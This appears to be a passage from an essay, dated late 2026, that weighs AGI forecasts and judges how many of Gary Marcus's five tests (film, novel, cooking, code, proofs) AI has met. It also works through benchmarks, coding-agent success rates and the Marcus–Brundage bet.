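Metaculus users have moved their date for fully general AI a decade earlier, though not steadily. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, as shown beside a related question, Anthony (2020). It was September 2032 in March 2026 and 8 November 2030 in the second half of 2026. The date for weakly general AI has moved much less, from 2028 to 3 September 2027.

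Metaculus users give fully general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028. Interpolating linearly between that date and their median date gives a probability of about 32% by the start of 2029 and 42% by the end. They give weakly general AI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029. Someone who shared these views could reasonably say, as Musk did, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" about weakly general AI, but not about fully general AI.

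The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has changed its forecasts faster. In 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, ran the group's model with his median value for every input. The result was March 2032 for the arrival of an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By April 2026 the group had moved its forecast for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

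In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Musk's forecast of superhuman AI at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 is similar, but he wrote that AI "will" do this, while these forecasters, some of the most bullish in the field, give it roughly even odds.

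Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecaster's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

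Some prominent researchers expect AGI much later. In 2025 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer". Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI at Tesla, thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Both quotations are in Taylor's collection, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still listed Karpathy's estimate as about a decade in 2026. Both men spoke before the release of GPT-6 Astra and before Metaculus users moved their forecast more than two years earlier, so either may have changed his mind since.

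## How many of the five tests has AI met by December 2026?

AI has probably passed two of the five tests, reading a novel and formalising proofs, so Musk's side is still one short of the three it needs. The film and code tests are disputed, and AI has not passed the cooking test. These are rough judgments, because Marcus set no thresholds and researchers have mostly measured related skills rather than the tests as he wrote them.

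### Film

The clearest comparison between AI and people comes from Movie Facts and Fibs, a benchmark presented in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-six people watched 53 full-length films and wrote 868 pairs of claims about them. Each pair contains a true claim and a slightly altered, false version of it. A model sees one claim at a time and scores only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing gets 25%. The films are old and have few online reviews, which makes it less likely that a model read about them in training.

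Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 22 models, got 63.8% of the pairs right. People who had watched the film and answered from memory got 84.1%. On single claims the gap was smaller, 79.8% against 90.5%. (Someone who is right about 80% of claims, independently, gets both claims in a pair right only 0.8² = 64% of the time.)

Gemini relied mostly on the dialogue. It scored 58.9% with subtitles alone and 37.9% with images alone, which were still frames spread evenly across the film. When the researchers instead supplied frames from the relevant scene, most of the models they tried did better, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the right moment in a long film.

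A soundtrack also helps a lot. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option multiple-choice questions about 61 films from 1963 or earlier. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.3% from 256 silent frames and 61.1% from the whole film with sound. People scored 82.0% on a sample of ten films.

That comparison did not test people and models under quite the same conditions. The researchers dropped 151 questions so that models given only the title and year would score no better than guessing, but they tested people on questions from before this cut. People could also go back and check the film. Some of the questions, such as where the camera is or which character smokes, go beyond what Marcus asked for.

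Both studies found a gap of about 20 points, but neither tested the best models of late 2026. Bamman and colleagues ran only the smaller, cheaper models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the films themselves.

Marcus wanted AI to explain a film, which is harder than answering a multiple-choice question. In November, *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, with 6,327 questions on 94 films released since 2023. One question is about how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A full answer has to connect a promise at minute 35, an admission at minute 61 and a disappointment at minute 112. An AI judge compares each written answer with a list of claims. Recall is the share of the essential claims that the answer includes. Precision covers only the listed claims that the answer takes a position on, and is the share of those it gets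 right. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1.

The best model working from video, Qwen3.6 with subtitles, had an F1 score of only 0.304 and included 28% of the essential claims. The study has no human score to compare this with, though, and an ordinary viewer would probably leave out many of those claims too. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and which usually trail the best private ones.

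Newer private models do appear in *CineSubBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand films from their subtitles in several languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a composite score of 78.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 74.7 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had 65.5. These scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures above, and the models read subtitles instead of watching the films.

The film test is therefore disputed. AI can already explain much about who the characters are and what drives them, at least when the characters talk about it. But the direct comparisons with people show a large gap, and only a test of the current best models would show whether they have closed it.

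### Novel

A fair test needs a novel that the model has not already read about, as LaMDA's remarks about *Les Misérables* showed. Bamman and colleagues measured the same problem with films. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each answered about 40% of the original questions correctly when given only a film's title and year, while random guessing would get 25%.

Screenplays of recent films are a reasonable substitute for new novels. Shaar and colleagues gave some models the screenplay instead of the film. The best of these models, Qwen3.8, included about half of the essential claims and reached an F1 score of 0.544. But Qwen3.8 is a fairly small model, and the average screenplay is about 31,000 tokens (pieces of words), much shorter than most novels.

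The way the researchers built the benchmark provides better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and reference answers, which concern what characters know, believe and wrongly assume. Two people independently reviewed 150 of the questions. Both wanted to keep 85.3% of the answers, and both judged 80.4% of the underlying claims to be factually supported. So a leading model can usually reason sensibly about characters' minds, beyond the literal text. But it worked from selected scenes and another model's notes, and it may already have known some of the films.

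On this evidence, AI has probably met the novel test if "reliably" means about as well as an ordinary reader. I am much less confident that it meets a stricter standard, because about one claim in five failed to satisfy both reviewers. The forecasters who gave AI a 99% chance of passing were predicting whether it would pass before 2030, not whether it already could.

### Cooking

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, told Marcus in September 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". He added that the rate of improvement was "not even 0.1 per year".

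It isn't clear what the 0.1 measures. If Brooks meant a tenth of a human's productivity, robots improving at that rate would reach only about a third of human productivity by the end of 2029. If he meant a tenth of a percentage point, they would hardly have improved. Barnett's rules for the cooking test allow a robot 130% of a professional cook's time, so it would need to work at about 77% of the cook's speed. On either reading, robots would not reach that speed by the end of 2029 unless progress accelerates.

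Brooks was responding to a claim about a billion humanoid robots, not about cooking. A robot cook doesn't have to look like a person, and a prototype could pass the test long before anyone sold one. Still, if deployed humanoids do so little useful work, a robot that could already cook competently in any kitchen would be surprising. The cooking test is unmet, and of the five tests it is the one Musk's side should count on least.

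### Code

Reliability seems to have replaced program length as the main obstacle for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

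The rates also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

These tasks differ from Marcus's because OpenAI's researchers are experts, whereas Marcus wanted AI to work from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert. A research task can also fail for reasons other than a bug. But a person would usually need weeks to write 10,000 lines of careful code, and the success rate was already lower for the longer tasks, so it's hard to call AI reliable at work of that length.

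Computer games are closer to Marcus's test because anyone can describe one. *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks predictions about AI making a whole game from a one-paragraph prompt. The author consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, which rated the easier version as having probably come true, citing games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of these took more human guidance than one paragraph, but thought a model with good supporting software could probably meet the standard. The harder version required an original game with at least ten hours of play, as good as one of the author's favourites. Both models rated this as clearly beyond AI so far.

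Evidence of this kind cannot establish that a program is "bug-free", which is a very demanding standard. Suppose bugs occur at random, at an average rate of r per line. The chance that 10,000 lines contain none is then e^(−10,000r). For a 50% chance, the programmer, human or AI, can average at most one bug per 14,400 lines or so. For a 90% chance, the limit is about one per 95,000 lines.

AI has therefore not met the code test as literally worded. People dispute whether it has met the version on Manifold, which allows AI as many mistakes as a human programmer. AI can build some complete programs from a plain request, but according to OpenAI's own figures, it still fails at a lot of work that the company's researchers would expect a colleague to finish.

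### Proofs

AI has made its most impressive progress on the test that demands the most expertise. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra formalised OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that both proofs have versions a computer can check.

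These are new proofs of extremely hard results. If AI can help formalise them, it can probably formalise most ordinary published proofs, at least in fields that already have good libraries of formal mathematics.

These few famous successes don't show how often AI would succeed on "arbitrary" proofs picked by somebody else, because the researchers chose the problems and had every reason to persist until the computer accepted the result. Published proofs also cite earlier results, which the AI has to formalise too if no library contains them. The computer checks only that the steps prove the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original theorem.

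I'd call this test probably met if "arbitrary" means typical, and unproved if it means any proof a judge might choose.

### Could one system pass three?

Musk's side most plausibly meets three tests with the novel, the proofs and the code. All three involve reading and writing text, and a general-purpose model such as Astra can attempt each. The single-system rule would therefore make little difference if a judge accepted human-level code.

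It could matter more if the judge insisted on code without bugs. Musk's side would then need the film test, and the evidence on films and proofs comes from different companies' models. Gemini did best in both comparisons of models with people on films, while Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. Musk could combine these results under the 2022 wording, but under the rule Marcus added in 2024, somebody would have to show that Astra can follow a film or that Gemini can formalise proofs.

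### The bet with Miles Brundage

A panel of judges may eventually rule on four of the five tests, because Marcus found someone else to bet with. On 30 December 2024, he and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The table groups the tasks by the level of human ability that Marcus and Brundage thought each required.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
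| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; formalise arbitrary proofs |

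If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage therefore needs a 20/22 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both men promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

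The two men choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They assess what is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has tried a particular task. That budget is generous, since $1 million would pay for about 43 days of coding agents even at $23,000 a day, the highest spending Udinmwen reported among AI researchers.

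Marcus and Brundage left out the cooking test because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They made the film test harder by also requiring the AI to follow plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up.

They made the proof test more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges will pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI must formalise all 20. In return, the proofs may use only results that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can reach from those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. An AI that succeeds on 75% of proofs, which is enough for Manifold's market, would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of formalising all 20. At a 95% success rate its chance would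 be 36%, and it would need a rate of about 97% to have a 50% chance.

Other tasks have no such rule. One reader who replied to Marcus and Brundage pointed out that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke. Another noted that 10,000 lines of an operating system's core are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of a simple website. A third asked how an AI should answer when a film is ambiguous, and Marcus said that "hard to say", with considerations on each side, would be a great answer.

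On Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning this bet. The site also has a forecast of 96% that AI will pass more than two of his original five tests before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because Brundage needs AI to do much more than Musk does, and two years sooner. Musk could win if AI understood a film and a novel and wrote a working program. Even if AI did everything on Brundage's list that ordinary adults and experts can do, it would complete six tasks, and he needs eight. The other two would have to be the proofs and one prize-calibre achievement, or two prize-calibre achievements.

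We may also learn less about Musk's forecast from the panel's decision than we might expect, because three failures settle the bet. If AI can't write prize-calibre books or screenplays, or make Nobel-calibre discoveries, the judges can declare Marcus the winner without ruling on the film, the novel, the code or the proofs. If they do rule on them, they will apply the looser standard that forbids only completely separate systems.

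### "Approximately zero"

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". He said machines still make things up, which matters for at least the film, biography and legal tasks.

A count of zero is easiest to defend if solving a task means doing it reliably, on examples that the AI's developers did not choose. By that standard, the evidence falls short for both novels and bug-free code. But zero seems too low if the standard is what AI can usually do. The reviewers' verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers suggest that it understands stories fairly well, and the Navier–Stokes work seriously challenges Marcus's view on both proofs and discoveries. OpenAI disclosed its result after he wrote, so he could not have taken it into account.

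Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at the speed of progress instead, comparing forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI development. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress.

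Todd was not answering Marcus directly, and AI can exceed most people's forecasts without passing any of the ten tasks. But his findings give reason to doubt that a low count in September 2026 is a good guide to the count at the end of 2027, let alone 2029.
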